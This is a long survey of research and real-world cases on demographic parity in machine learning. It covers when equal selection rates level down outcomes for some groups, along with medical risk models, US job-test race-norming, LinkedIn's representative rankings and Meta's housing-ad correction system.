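Liu and colleagues proved for lenders that the best way to reach parity never lowers the selection rate of the group that was selected less often. This guarantee extends to classifiers that may use the sensitive attribute. For these classifiers, reaching parity this way can lower the share of that group's selected members who are qualified, but never raise it.

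Without the attribute, this guarantee disappears. The best group-blind classifier that satisfies parity gives each applicant a cut-off that depends on which group they resemble:

cut-off = usual cut-off + λ × (chance of being in Group A ÷ Group A's share − chance of being in Group B ÷ Group B's share)

Both chances are estimates from the applicant's other features, and λ is the number that makes the selection rates equal. Suppose the groups are the same size, the usual cut-off is 0.5 and λ is 0.1. Someone whose features suggest an 80% chance of being in Group A faces a cut-off of 0.5 + 0.1 × (1.6 − 0.4) = 0.62, and someone with a 20% chance faces one of 0.38. A member of Group B who resembles Group A and has a 60% chance of repaying would therefore get a loan under the usual cut-off but not under the cut-off of 0.62. Yang and colleagues call such people "masked" candidates.

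Whether Group B gains overall depends on how many of its members are masked and where they stand relative to the cut-off. Both groups can gain, both can lose, or one can gain at the other's expense. The following example, with 1,000 applicants in each group, shows how both can lose.

| Type of applicant | Group A | Group B | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 200 | 200 | 90% |
| Borderline | 300 | 100 | 55% |
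| Risky | 500 | 700 | 5% |

A lender that sees only an applicant's type and wants as few errors as possible approves the safe and borderline applicants, which gives the two groups selection rates of 50% and 30%. It can equalise these rates with the least loss of accuracy by refusing every borderline applicant, which brings both down to 20%. Accuracy falls by just 2 points, but 100 members of Group B lose their loans, about 55 of whom would have repaid, and nobody in either group gains.

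A lender that could see each applicant's group could refuse 200 of the borderline applicants in Group A and leave decisions for Group B unchanged. Both selection rates would then be 30%, accuracy would fall by 1 point instead of 2, and no member of Group B would lose a loan.

This supports the levelling-down argument that Mittelstadt and colleagues made from examples. The 2026 paper proves under what conditions the harm can happen, but it does not measure how often real data meet them.

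### Models with the same gap that reject different people

Models with equal parity gaps can treat the disadvantaged group very differently. Kim and colleagues compared four ways of training a neural network towards parity:

- The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues reprices mistakes until the selection rates are close.
- A penalty method adds the squared difference between the groups' average scores to the training objective.
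- An adversarial method trains a second network to guess each person's group from the classifier's scores, and trains the classifier to defeat it.
- Their own method, Fairness Through Matching, pairs people in one group with similar people in the other and penalises differences between their scores.

They then counted reversals they considered undesirable, such as when the constrained network rejected a member of the disadvantaged group whom an ordinary network had accepted. On the US census data, where acceptance means a prediction of high income, the ordinary network accepted 354 of 4,102 women and 2,330 of 8,476 men. The table compares the four methods at a gap of about 5 points in average score.

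| Method | Women newly rejected | Women newly accepted | Women accepted in total | Men accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reductions | 13 | 262 | 603 | 1,723 |
| Penalty | 104 | 0 | 250 | 134 |
| Adversarial | 52 | 93 | 395 | 1,378 |
| Matching | 11 | 29 | 372 | 966 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise the first column, where their own method does best, but the other columns matter at least as much. The reductions method newly rejected two more women than matching did, but newly accepted nine times as many. The penalty method levelled down severely, accepting 94% fewer men and 29% fewer women, and no woman gained. Judged only by the gap in average scores, all four models would look equally fair.

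These networks could use sex as an input, so by Yang and colleagues' theorem the best rule would not have newly rejected any women. But training adjusts the whole network, which changes the order of people within each group as well as the difference between groups, so it doesn't find the best rule. Kim and colleagues measured the change in order with a rank correlation, which equals 1 if a constrained network puts people in the same order as the ordinary one. For women in the census data, at a 10-point gap in average score, the correlation was 0.97 with matching, 0.94 with reductions, 0.88 with the adversarial method and 0.76 with the penalty.

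In the Dutch census data, the ordinary network accepted 1,723 women, and the constrained ones newly rejected between 0 and 85 of them. In the German credit data, the ordinary network accepted only 14 women. Every method newly rejected three or four of these, and none newly accepted more than one woman, but the test set has just 200 people.

The worst results came from a bank's marketing records, where the groups are defined by age and the label is whether a customer opened a savings deposit. The ordinary network accepted 45 people in the group that Kim and colleagues treat as disadvantaged. Matching rejected 10 of them, reductions 14, the adversarial method 34 and the penalty method all 45. This is probably mainly because the group began with the higher selection rate, 26% against 11%, so parity pushed its rate down. The clinic that has to treat equal shares of a sicker and a healthier group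 has the same problem.

Kim and colleagues assume that the ordinary network ranks people correctly, but some of the women it accepted must have had low incomes, so a reversal is not necessarily a mistake. Their counts of the women each method turned away don't show how many were qualified.

Matching on similar features also preserves parity better within smaller groups. When the methods were compared at the same overall gap of 12 points in average score in the Dutch data, the gap in selection rates among married people was 20 points with matching, 24 with the adversarial method, 26 with reductions and 37 with the penalty. This addresses Dwork and colleagues' warning that parity for a whole group doesn't guarantee parity within its subgroups.

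The relative size of the groups also affects who loses. In *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) find that training with standard parity penalties biases predictions toward the pattern of the group with the most data. Similarly, the lender in Liu and colleagues' model sets the common approval rate to suit the larger group.

The same loss of accuracy can be harmless or very harmful to qualified members of a minority. In the earlier example with 1,800 applicants in Group A and 200 in Group B, parity lowered a perfect predictor's accuracy by 3 points without denying a loan to any qualified member of Group B. If the base rates are reversed, so that 30% of the majority and 60% of the minority are qualified, the most accurate parity rule approves 30% of both groups. Accuracy again falls by 3 points, but the rule refuses 60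 of the minority's 120 qualified members.

### Studies that find little or no loss

Several experiments suggest that equality can be achieved with little loss of accuracy. Lipton and colleagues repeated their comparison on five public datasets, using sex or marital status as the sensitive attribute. The last column of the table gives the impact ratio that separate cut-offs achieved at the same accuracy as the group-blind parity method.

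| Prediction | Ordinary classifier: accuracy | Ratio | Group-blind parity method: accuracy | Ratio | Ratio with separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 85% | 0.31 | 85% | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Customer subscribes | 89% | 0.82 | 89% | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default | 82% | 0.88 | 74% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee leaves | 87% | 0.65 | 86% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer leaves | 80% | 0.49 | 79% | 0.84 | 1.00 |

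In three of the five datasets, separate cut-offs reached parity with a loss of no more than about 1 point of accuracy. In the credit card data, the comparison was at 74% accuracy because the group-blind method did so badly. But the ordinary classifier's selection rates were only 2 points apart, so separate cut-offs could presumably have closed the gap while losing much less than 8 points of accuracy. The census data are the exception, because at 85% accuracy separate cut-offs brought women's selection rate to only about half of men's.

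These losses are small partly because the gaps were small in percentage points. The subscription classifier selected 3% of one group and 4% of the other, so equalising the rates meant changing very few decisions. In the customer-loss data the gap was 15 points, but the loss from parity was still only about 1 point, which suggests that many customers were close to the cut-off. The group-blind method was much less reliable. It lowered the ratio in the income and credit card default datasets, and in the credit card data it also made the classifier less accurate.

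The best-known finding of negligible loss concerns a different criterion. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four cases in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people or places:

| Setting | Number selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
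| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Set by inspectors' capacity | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students likely to drop out in San Salvador | 10,000 | Students of normal age for their grade and older ones |
| Help for school projects likely to miss their funding goal on DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site | 1,000 | Richer and poorer schools |

The first three grew out of work with government agencies. The fourth was a hypothetical programme that used public data.

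In each case they kept the total number selected fixed and set a separate cut-off for each group, so that the programme would reach the same share of those in need in each group. This criterion is equal opportunity, not demographic parity. They chose the cut-offs using past data and tested them on later data, as an agency would have to.

Among people in Johnson County who would later go to jail, the chosen ordinary models reached white people at a rate 40% to 100% higher than Black people. The adjusted cut-offs brought the two rates close together. Precision, the share of selected people who really were in need, changed by less than 1 percentage point in all four settings, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In an initial test of many models for Johnson County, precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points.

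Equal opportunity would therefore have divided the programmes' places more fairly while helping about as many people in need as before. However, some white people at risk of jail would have lost a place to Black people at similar risk.

Requiring equal selection rates might have reduced accuracy more. If Black residents were more likely to go to jail, reaching an equal share of those at risk in each group would mean selecting a larger share of Black residents, which parity would forbid. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was small partly because there were few places to fill. The cut-off then falls among people with very high scores, so many people just below it are also in need, and exchanging places loses little accuracy. They expect larger losses where programmes have more places, or where the model is much worse at predicting need in one group.

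They partly tested the first condition. In the Johnson County data, precision stayed about the same at every list size they tried. But scarcity doesn't always make the loss from equality small. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, parity caused the greatest loss when the lender had the fewest loans to make, because all the safest applicants were in Group A. The loss depends on whether the group that gains places has enough strong candidates just below the cut-off.

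Exact equality also reduces accuracy more than partial equality does. Kim and colleagues' most accurate version of matching was 83.0% accurate on the census data with a parity gap of 5.4 points, and 81.0% accurate with a gap of 3.3 points. At that stage, accuracy fell by about one point for each further point cut from the gap. This fits the curve Kamiran and Calders found.

### The limits of existing data

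Every accuracy figure above measures agreement with a recorded label, and Hardt and colleagues warn that such labels may be unreliable or biased. Johnson County's label, a jail booking, depends on what the police do as well as what residents do.

Researchers can check whether a method recovers the fair labels only when they create the bias in the data themselves. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* reports that its method predicted the hidden fair labels accurately in artificial data. For real data, it could report only that its decisions stayed close to the recorded labels, which is reassuring only if those labels are fair.

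Better statistics would not solve this. Hardt and colleagues construct two imaginary worlds with exactly the same relationship between group, outcome and score:

- In one, the most accurate score combines a person's record with their group, or with a stand-in for it such as the language they speak at home. The score looks like profiling.
- In the other, the most accurate score is simply a person's wealth, which determines how likely they are to repay and differs between groups.

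An experiment that compares selection rates, error rates and accuracy would give identical results in both worlds. Someone might reasonably want to correct the score in only one of them, but to decide that, they would need to know what the features mean and what causes the outcome.

Many of the standard datasets also don't describe a decision about who receives something. One census model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. People don't apply for that outcome, so a woman the model newly "rejects" loses nothing, and it is unclear what being qualified would mean. The Dutch census label is a high-level occupation, and the bank's label is whether a customer bought a product. In three of Lipton and colleagues' five datasets, a positive prediction means that someone will default, quit a job or stop being a customer. Researchers can equalise such predictions to test whether an algorithm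 reorders people, which is how Kim and colleagues mainly use the data, but the results provide little evidence about whether equal access to loans or jobs would harm anybody.

Credit and admissions records are closer to real decisions, and the government projects that Rodolfa and colleagues drew on are closer still. But rerunning old decisions assumes that nobody's behaviour would change. The borrowers in the 2003 credit data could not respond to a lower cut-off, and a student rejected by a simulated college never has to find another course. These results therefore leave out any effect of parity on how people prepare or on how lenders later judge a group.

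## Experiments on medical data

Doctors use predictions of illness to decide whom to treat, so medical records are closer to real decisions than census data. They are also a hard test for demographic parity, because many diseases are more common in one group than another. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) gives the example of breast cancer, which is more common in women than in men for hormonal reasons. A screening model that flagged equal shares of both sexes would have to miss cancers in women or raise false alarms in men.

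### Equal rates and unequal risk

Being selected for treatment isn't always good for the patient. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol but can have side effects. US guidelines recommend them partly based on a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *The Meaning of Thresholds* (Foryciarz, 2021) describes the guidelines' 7.5% threshold as the risk above which the benefits outweigh the harms.

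Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, explain how to derive such a threshold. In the simplest case,

threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit),

where "harm" is the harm of treating someone who would have stayed well, and "benefit" is the benefit of treating someone who would have become ill. A threshold of 7.5% implies that the benefit is about 12 times the harm. If the benefit and harm are the same in two groups, and the model is calibrated in both, the best threshold is also the same.

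Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients in one group and 150 of 1,000 in another have a risk above 7.5%. A clinic that prescribes statins to 225 people in each group withholds them from 75 people in the first group who should have them and gives them to 75 in the second who are better off without them. If there are enough statins for everyone, the clinic doesn't need to withhold them from the first group to prescribe more to the second, and on average both groups are worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar case in which parity requires doctors to treat more minority patients, even though the treatment is expected to harm the additional patients.

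### Penalising differences in predicted risk

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested parity on three databases.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| STARR, records from Stanford's hospitals | 198,644 | Death in hospital, a stay of seven days or more, readmission within 30 days |
| Optum CDM, US insurance claims | 8,074,571 | A stay of seven days or more, readmission within 30 days |
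| MIMIC-III, intensive care records from Boston | 26,170 | Death in intensive care or in hospital, an intensive care stay of more than three or seven days |

They grouped patients by age, sex and, where the data allowed, race and ethnicity, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping. For each, they trained an ordinary neural network, then others with a penalty on differences between the predictions for each group and those for all patients. They tried ten penalty weights, from 0.001 to 10. The parity version compares the predictions for all patients. Other versions compare only patients with the same outcome, which pushes the model towards equal opportunity or equalized odds.

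The main measure of performance was the AUROC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah summarise the effect of the penalties as a nearly universal decline in performance within groups, but their detailed results for parity are more mixed. The equal opportunity and equalized odds penalties made predictions worse for every group, with few exceptions. The parity penalty sometimes made them worse, sometimes changed little and occasionally helped.

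The clearest improvement was for Black patients at Stanford. The ordinary readmission model had an AUROC of 0.66 for them, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 for the other groups. With a fairly strong parity penalty, their AUROC rose to 0.69. But the test set was a tenth of the data, and 5.8% of the 7,813 Black patients were readmitted, so the result depends on only about 45 readmitted Black patients and the increase could easily be due to chance.

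The losses within groups came from retraining the model, since setting separate cut-offs for each group would have left each group's AUROC unchanged. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah acknowledge that their penalties may exaggerate the tradeoffs compared with methods that impose the criterion as a strict constraint.

The ordinary models were well calibrated in each group. The parity penalty worsened calibration less than the other penalties did in many cases, but just as much in some. Deaths by age show how much calibration and parity can conflict. At Stanford, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89, and 2.1% of all patients. If the average prediction were 2.1% at every age, the model would predict about half the actual risk for the oldest patients and more than three times the actual risk for those aged 30 to 44. In the experiment, every type of penalty made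 the same score correspond to different risks at different ages, mainly in a few age groups.

### When guidelines fix the threshold

Poor calibration can change a patient's treatment when a guideline sets the threshold. If a model estimates a 6% risk for someone whose real risk is 10%, that person falls below the 7.5% threshold and may not be offered a statin.

Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) describes a study led by Agata Foryciarz. Her team used data on more than 25,000 people aged 40 to 79 to compare two ways of adjusting a cardiovascular risk calculator for Black women, white women, Black men and white men: recalibrating the scores separately for each group, and training a new model to satisfy equalized odds.

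Compared with recalibration, the equalized odds model would have led doctors to prescribe statins to more people who didn't need them and fewer who did. Stanford HAI doesn't say how many patients this would have affected. Recalibration matched the guidelines better for patients at low risk, but error rates still differed between groups, especially at high risk.

Foryciarz's team did not test parity, but Pfohl, Xu and colleagues argue that it has the same problem when risk differs between groups. Enforcing either criterion typically moves the effective threshold away from the best one or makes the model less accurate. In their statin experiments, they trained models to equalise error rates or other performance measures, or to do better for the worst-served group. These models typically gave no group a greater net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. This finding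 depends on disease being recorded equally well in every group and on there being enough treatment for everyone who should have it.

### Whether the worst-served group gains

A model can often infer a patient's sex or race from an X-ray. Some engineers try to remove this information from the model's internal representation of the image. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that removing it completely implies demographic parity, because if the representation has the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions based on it. If a disease is more common in one group, any useful model that satisfies parity must have different error rates across groups.

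Parikh and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The Dutch census data show the effect clearly, although they aren't medical. Removing information about sex cut the parity gap from 30 points to 1, but it also widened the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31 and lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. They also found that most well-known methods fail to remove the information fully, which may explain why earlier studies reported benefits from trying to remove it.

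They also point out that if new diagnostic criteria make a disease more common in one group, a model that satisfied parity may no longer do so, even though the model hasn't changed. Equalized odds would still hold, provided that the features of people with and without the disease stayed the same within each group.

*Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) tested a related approach that edits the X-rays to hide signs of age and sex. A version based on a convolutional network ranked last of six approaches on performance for the worst-served group. A version based on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, did about as well as using the original images. Neither version clearly improved performance for that group.

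Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, propose testing for levelling down by checking whether a fairness method increases any group's errors compared with a well-tuned ordinary model. On seven image datasets, including two of skin conditions, many specialised fairness methods did not reliably beat the ordinary model. A simpler technique, training on altered copies of the images, often improved both fairness and accuracy.

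For the skin images, accuracy is a weak measure of benefit. About 86% of the images in each dataset show no malignancy, so a model that never detected cancer would be about 86% accurate. Higher accuracy for a group doesn't necessarily mean that the model detects more of the cancers in that group.

Studies of other clinical predictions also show that a narrower gap and a better result for the worst-served group are different things:

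- In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, the share of cases detected among people over 50, the worst-served group, rose by 22 points. Detection fell among people under 30, so the gap between age groups widened by 12 points. Across five repetitions with different random splits, the gap narrowed in three, widened in one and stayed the same in one.
- *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* studied patients taking medication for opioid addiction. Three fairness methods narrowed the gap between Black and white patients in false predictions that they would leave treatment early. In some cases, both groups' error rates got worse.
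- *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* used a tool called Disparate Impact Remover, which edits the features to make them more alike across groups. For one type of heart failure, the original model missed Black patients at 0.78 times the rate for white patients. The tool raised this ratio to 0.87, which reduced Black patients' relative advantage. The ratio alone doesn't reveal whether the model missed more Black patients or fewer white ones.

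The opioid study also tested reweighing, the Eindhoven group's method for balancing training data. For two kinds of model, reweighing narrowed the gap in false predictions between younger and older patients, but for two others it widened the gap.

Some fairness adjustments have little effect on predictive performance. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* found that debiased models had an average AUROC within 0.01 of the ordinary models in two datasets. But these adjustments aimed to equalise calibration or the share of cases missed, and both goals allow selection rates to differ when illness rates differ between groups. The result is therefore little evidence that demographic parity would have as small an effect.

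### Predicting illness instead of spending

In the best-known case of racial bias in a medical algorithm, parity would have made things worse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Patients who scored in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider enrolling those above the 55th percentile.

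The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted medical spending about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health systems wanted to find people with complex medical needs. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this difference, including barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in doctors.

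Black patients made up 11.9% of the records and 17.7% of those with a score high enough for automatic enrolment. These shares imply selection rates of about 4.5% for Black patients and 2.8% for white patients, an impact ratio of 0.63. Someone who looked only at selection rates would conclude that the algorithm disadvantaged white patients.

The table applies the study's percentages to 3,000 places, about 3% of the number of records in the study. The parity row is based on Black patients' share of all the records.

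| Rule | Black patients' share of places | Places for Black patients | Selection rate, Black patients | Selection rate, white patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 11.9% | 358 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| New model predicting spending | 14.1% | 423 | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Original algorithm | 17.7% | 531 | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| New model predicting chronic illness | 26.7% | 801 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Simulation that equalises health at the cut-off | 46.5% | 1,395 | 11.7% | 1.8% |

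Parity would take 173 places away from Black patients, while predicting illness instead of spending would give them 270 more. The spending label understated Black patients' needs, a kind of bias that defenders of parity often cite. But parity is the wrong correction here because Black patients were sicker, like the disadvantaged group in the earlier clinic example.

The 46.5% figure in the paper's abstract is probably too high as a forecast for a better model. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. It used patients' actual health, which a model can only predict, and it gave no places to sick white patients below the cut-off. The 26.7% figure comes from a model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained and tested on separate data.

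Changing the label from spending to illness did little harm to the programme's purpose. The 3% of patients whom the illness model ranked highest had 14.8% of active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the top 3% under the new spending model. They accounted for less of total spending (12.1% against 16.5%), but almost as much of the spending on emergencies and hospital stays that better care might prevent (18.2% against 18.7%). The study assumes that the sickest patients would benefit most from the extra care.

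Doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The expected share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new label that combined health with spending, without changing the rest of the method, which still excluded race. The new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

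## Equal-rate rules applied to real people

A few organisations have used rules close to demographic parity to make decisions about real people. US employment offices came closest in the 1980s, when they scored a job test separately by race. Later, LinkedIn changed which candidates recruiters see, and Meta changed which users see housing advertisements. Amsterdam used a different criterion when it tried to remove bias from a welfare model.

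### Percentiles by race on a US job test

State employment offices in the US send job seekers to employers with vacancies. In 1980 the US Employment Service, the Labor Department agency that advises these offices, wanted them to make more use of the General Aptitude Test Battery when choosing whom to send. Black test-takers scored about one standard deviation below white test-takers, which put the average Black test-taker at roughly the 16th percentile of white ones. According to Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, the agency feared that most employers would avoid a test with such a large disparity. It therefore changed the scoring:

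1. An office combined each applicant's results into five scores, one for each family of jobs.
2. It looked up each score in a table for the applicant's group (Black, Hispanic or other), which gave a percentile within that group.
3. It referred applicants to employers in order of percentile.

In one job family, a raw score of 300 became a percentile score of 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group, and nobody told applicants that the conversion tables differed by race.

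If the applicants resembled the people used to build the tables, this method achieved strong demographic parity, meaning equal referral rates at every cut-off. But the tables came from studies of people already in work, so they matched the applicants only approximately. Employers also still chose among the people they were sent, so equal referral rates did not guarantee equal hiring rates.

The Justice Department threatened to sue over reverse discrimination. In 1986 the two agencies agreed to stop expanding the system until a National Academy of Sciences committee had reviewed it. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the committee's 1989 report, estimates that the correlation between test scores and job performance averaged 0.3 and was between 0.2 and 0.4 for about 90% of jobs. At a correlation of 0.3, someone at the 16th percentile on the test has a 38% chance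 of being an above-average worker, compared with 62% for someone at the 84th percentile.

A test this weak rejects many people who could do the job, and more of them in groups with lower average scores. The committee compared ways of ranking applicants, using 72 studies with enough Black and white workers to analyse each group separately. The correlations in those studies were lower than the average for all jobs.

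| Ranking | Correlation with job performance | Minority applicants referred when 20% of others are |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.22 | 4% |
| Percentiles within each group | 0.20 | 20% |
| Scores adjusted so that equally good workers have equal chances | 0.20 | 19% |

The figures assume that a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. The studies contained tentative evidence that the test slightly overpredicted Black workers' performance. If it did, using percentiles within each group would lower the scores' correlation with performance from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee called a loss of this size trivial when an employer hires one applicant in three, but thought it would matter much more when there are ten or twenty candidates for every job.

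The last row of the table is a form of equal opportunity, and it gives almost the same result as parity. To achieve it, an office adds the following to each minority applicant's score:

(1 − r²) × difference between the groups' average scores,

where r is the correlation between score and performance. At r = 0.3 this closes 91% of the gap in scores, while parity closes all of it. With a perfect test, r is 1 and the adjustment disappears. Critics of parity usually begin with an accurate predictor, for which parity and equal opportunity can conflict sharply. For a predictor as weak as this one, most of the gap in scores doesn't correspond to any gap in performance, so parity also gives able workers in each group nearly the same chance.

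### The argument over the carpenters

The committee illustrated its case with 136 carpenters' scores on the test and supervisors' ratings of their work. Gottfredson, a critic of the report, used the same data to simulate raising Black carpenters' scores until the good workers among them passed about as often as good white workers.

| | White | Black, raw scores | Black, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
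| Good workers who pass | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Poor workers who pass | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All workers who pass | 69 of 91 (76%) | 13 of 45 (29%) | 31 of 45 (69%) |
| Share of those passing who are good workers | 87% | 62% | 45% |

With raw scores, half of the good Black carpenters would not have been referred. The adjustment reduces the number wrongly rejected from 8 to 2, but also passes 12 more poor performers. Exact parity would pass 34 Black carpenters, compared with 31 under the adjustment.

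Gottfredson concludes that if an employer hired everyone who passed, being Black would become strongly associated with being a poor worker. Some economic models predict this kind of damage to a group's reputation, which could eventually hurt the good workers too. But the carpenters are an extreme case. Supervisors rated 78% of the white carpenters as good and only 36% of the Black ones, whereas the committee's averages for the 72 jobs imply that if 78% of white workers were good, roughly 70% of Black workers would be. The sample of carpenters is also small, the pass marks were arbitrary, and the supervisors may have been biased.

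Gottfredson also argues that the committee's choice of statistical corrections led it to underestimate how well the test predicts performance. A more predictive test justifies a smaller adjustment. At a correlation of 0.5, equal opportunity would close only 75% of the gap in scores, so parity would adjust scores by more than equal opportunity requires.

Gottfredson also objects that most of the benefit goes to Black applicants who already scored fairly well, because offices refer the highest scorers first, whereas the committee justified the adjustment by pointing to able people with low scores. This is correct, but the adjustment doesn't harm able Black applicants with low scores. Their rank among Black applicants stays the same, and their rank among all applicants can only improve. White and Asian applicants with higher raw scores lose referrals.

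To protect those applicants, the committee proposed that an office draw up two lists, one by raw score and one by percentile within each group, and refer everyone near the top of either. In its example, an employer asks for four candidates. The top four by raw score are three white applicants and one Black applicant, and the top four by percentile are one white applicant and three Black applicants. The office would refer all six people in either top four. Nobody loses a referral, but each person competes with five others for the job instead of three.

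The committee also considered two ways to avoid adjusting scores by race:

- Employment offices could refer people at random from everyone above a low pass mark, as they had before. This made referrals a much poorer guide to performance, and minority applicants would still have had a lower referral rate.
- Test designers could choose questions on which the groups perform similarly. Illinois had done this for insurance agents' licensing exams since 1985, after a lawsuit by the Golden Rule Insurance Company. Over three years, the gap between Black and white candidates narrowed only modestly. The committee warned that such a test could become less reliable for people with middle and high scores, which would presumably make it worse at identifying able candidates in every group.

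Congress ended the debate before employment offices could try the two-list plan. Section 106 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* bans employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers referrals, hiring and promotion.

This is the closest any of these systems came to strict parity, but the only evidence on its effects is the committee's calculations of whom each rule would select, based on data on existing workers. It did not compare the later careers of people referred under adjusted scores with those of similar people referred under raw scores. Its calculations suggest that equal rates protected qualified Black workers from wrongful rejection.

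### Representative searches on LinkedIn

LinkedIn Recruiter lets employers search for job candidates. A model ranks the matching candidates by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi describe a change that their employer, LinkedIn, made to these rankings.

The new system makes the top results reflect the gender mix of everyone who matches the search. If 40% of them are women, at least 4 of the top 10 results must be women, and at least 40 of the top 100. The program fills the list from the top:

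1. If either gender is about to fall below its minimum, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender.
2. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that hasn't reached its maximum.

The order within each gender never changes, so a woman can't drop below another woman with a lower model score, but she can drop below a lower-scoring man if women have already reached their maximum at that point in the list.

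Geyik and colleagues call this equal opportunity because they treat everyone who matches the search as qualified. But someone can have the right job title and location without being good at the job, so the system is closer to conditional parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who match the search. Strict demographic parity would require the top results to reflect the gender mix of all LinkedIn's candidates, whatever job the recruiter was trying to fill.

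LinkedIn tested the change for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, showing the new rankings to a randomly chosen half. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The more under-represented gender typically had about 77% of its proportionate share of the top 100 places under the old ranking and about 99% under the new one. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates answered positively each changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then introduced the new ranking for all recruiters worldwide.

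Because LinkedIn assigned recruiters at random, this is good evidence that equalising the results did little harm to the business in the short term. Geyik and colleagues don't report hires or performance at work, so the experiment doesn't show whether recruiters hired different people, or better or worse ones. They also count messages for all candidates together, which could hide a fall in messages to qualified women in searches where women had been over-represented, or a rise elsewhere.

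### Housing advertisements on Meta

An advertiser on Meta can target everyone in a city and still reach mostly one group, because Meta's auction favours users who seem likely to respond. In 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit over this effect in housing advertisements. It agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which raises or lowers the advertiser's bids so that the mix of people who see an ad is closer to the mix who could have seen it.

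*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes the goal as statistical parity between the targeted and the actual audience, though the settlement allows some deviation. If men should account for 50% of an advertisement's views but account for only 40%, its "variance" is 10 percentage points. Among advertisements with at least 1,000 views, Meta must keep the variance to 10 points or less for gender in 91.7% of cases and for race in 81%. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

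Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the settlement counts views, not people, which is another way the system differs from parity. If an advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex accounts for 100 views, although only one woman has seen it. Meta can also leave its largest campaigns uncorrected. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views.

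To test the system, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements with a budget of $20 each. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as a housing advertisement, which should activate the system. The advertisements actually promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

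The system met the settlement's requirements. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 points without the system and below 10 with it. Gender differences were already small in most cases. But the corrected advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost the advertiser 12% more per thousand people reached.

Without the correction, 60–65% of the hair-product advertisement's audience was Black. When the advertisement was labelled as housing, which applied the correction, it reached fewer Black people and fewer women, the groups that had been seeing it most. In four of six comparisons, there were fewer viewers in both groups being compared, an outcome known as levelling down. The losses included the groups that anti-discrimination law is chiefly meant to protect.

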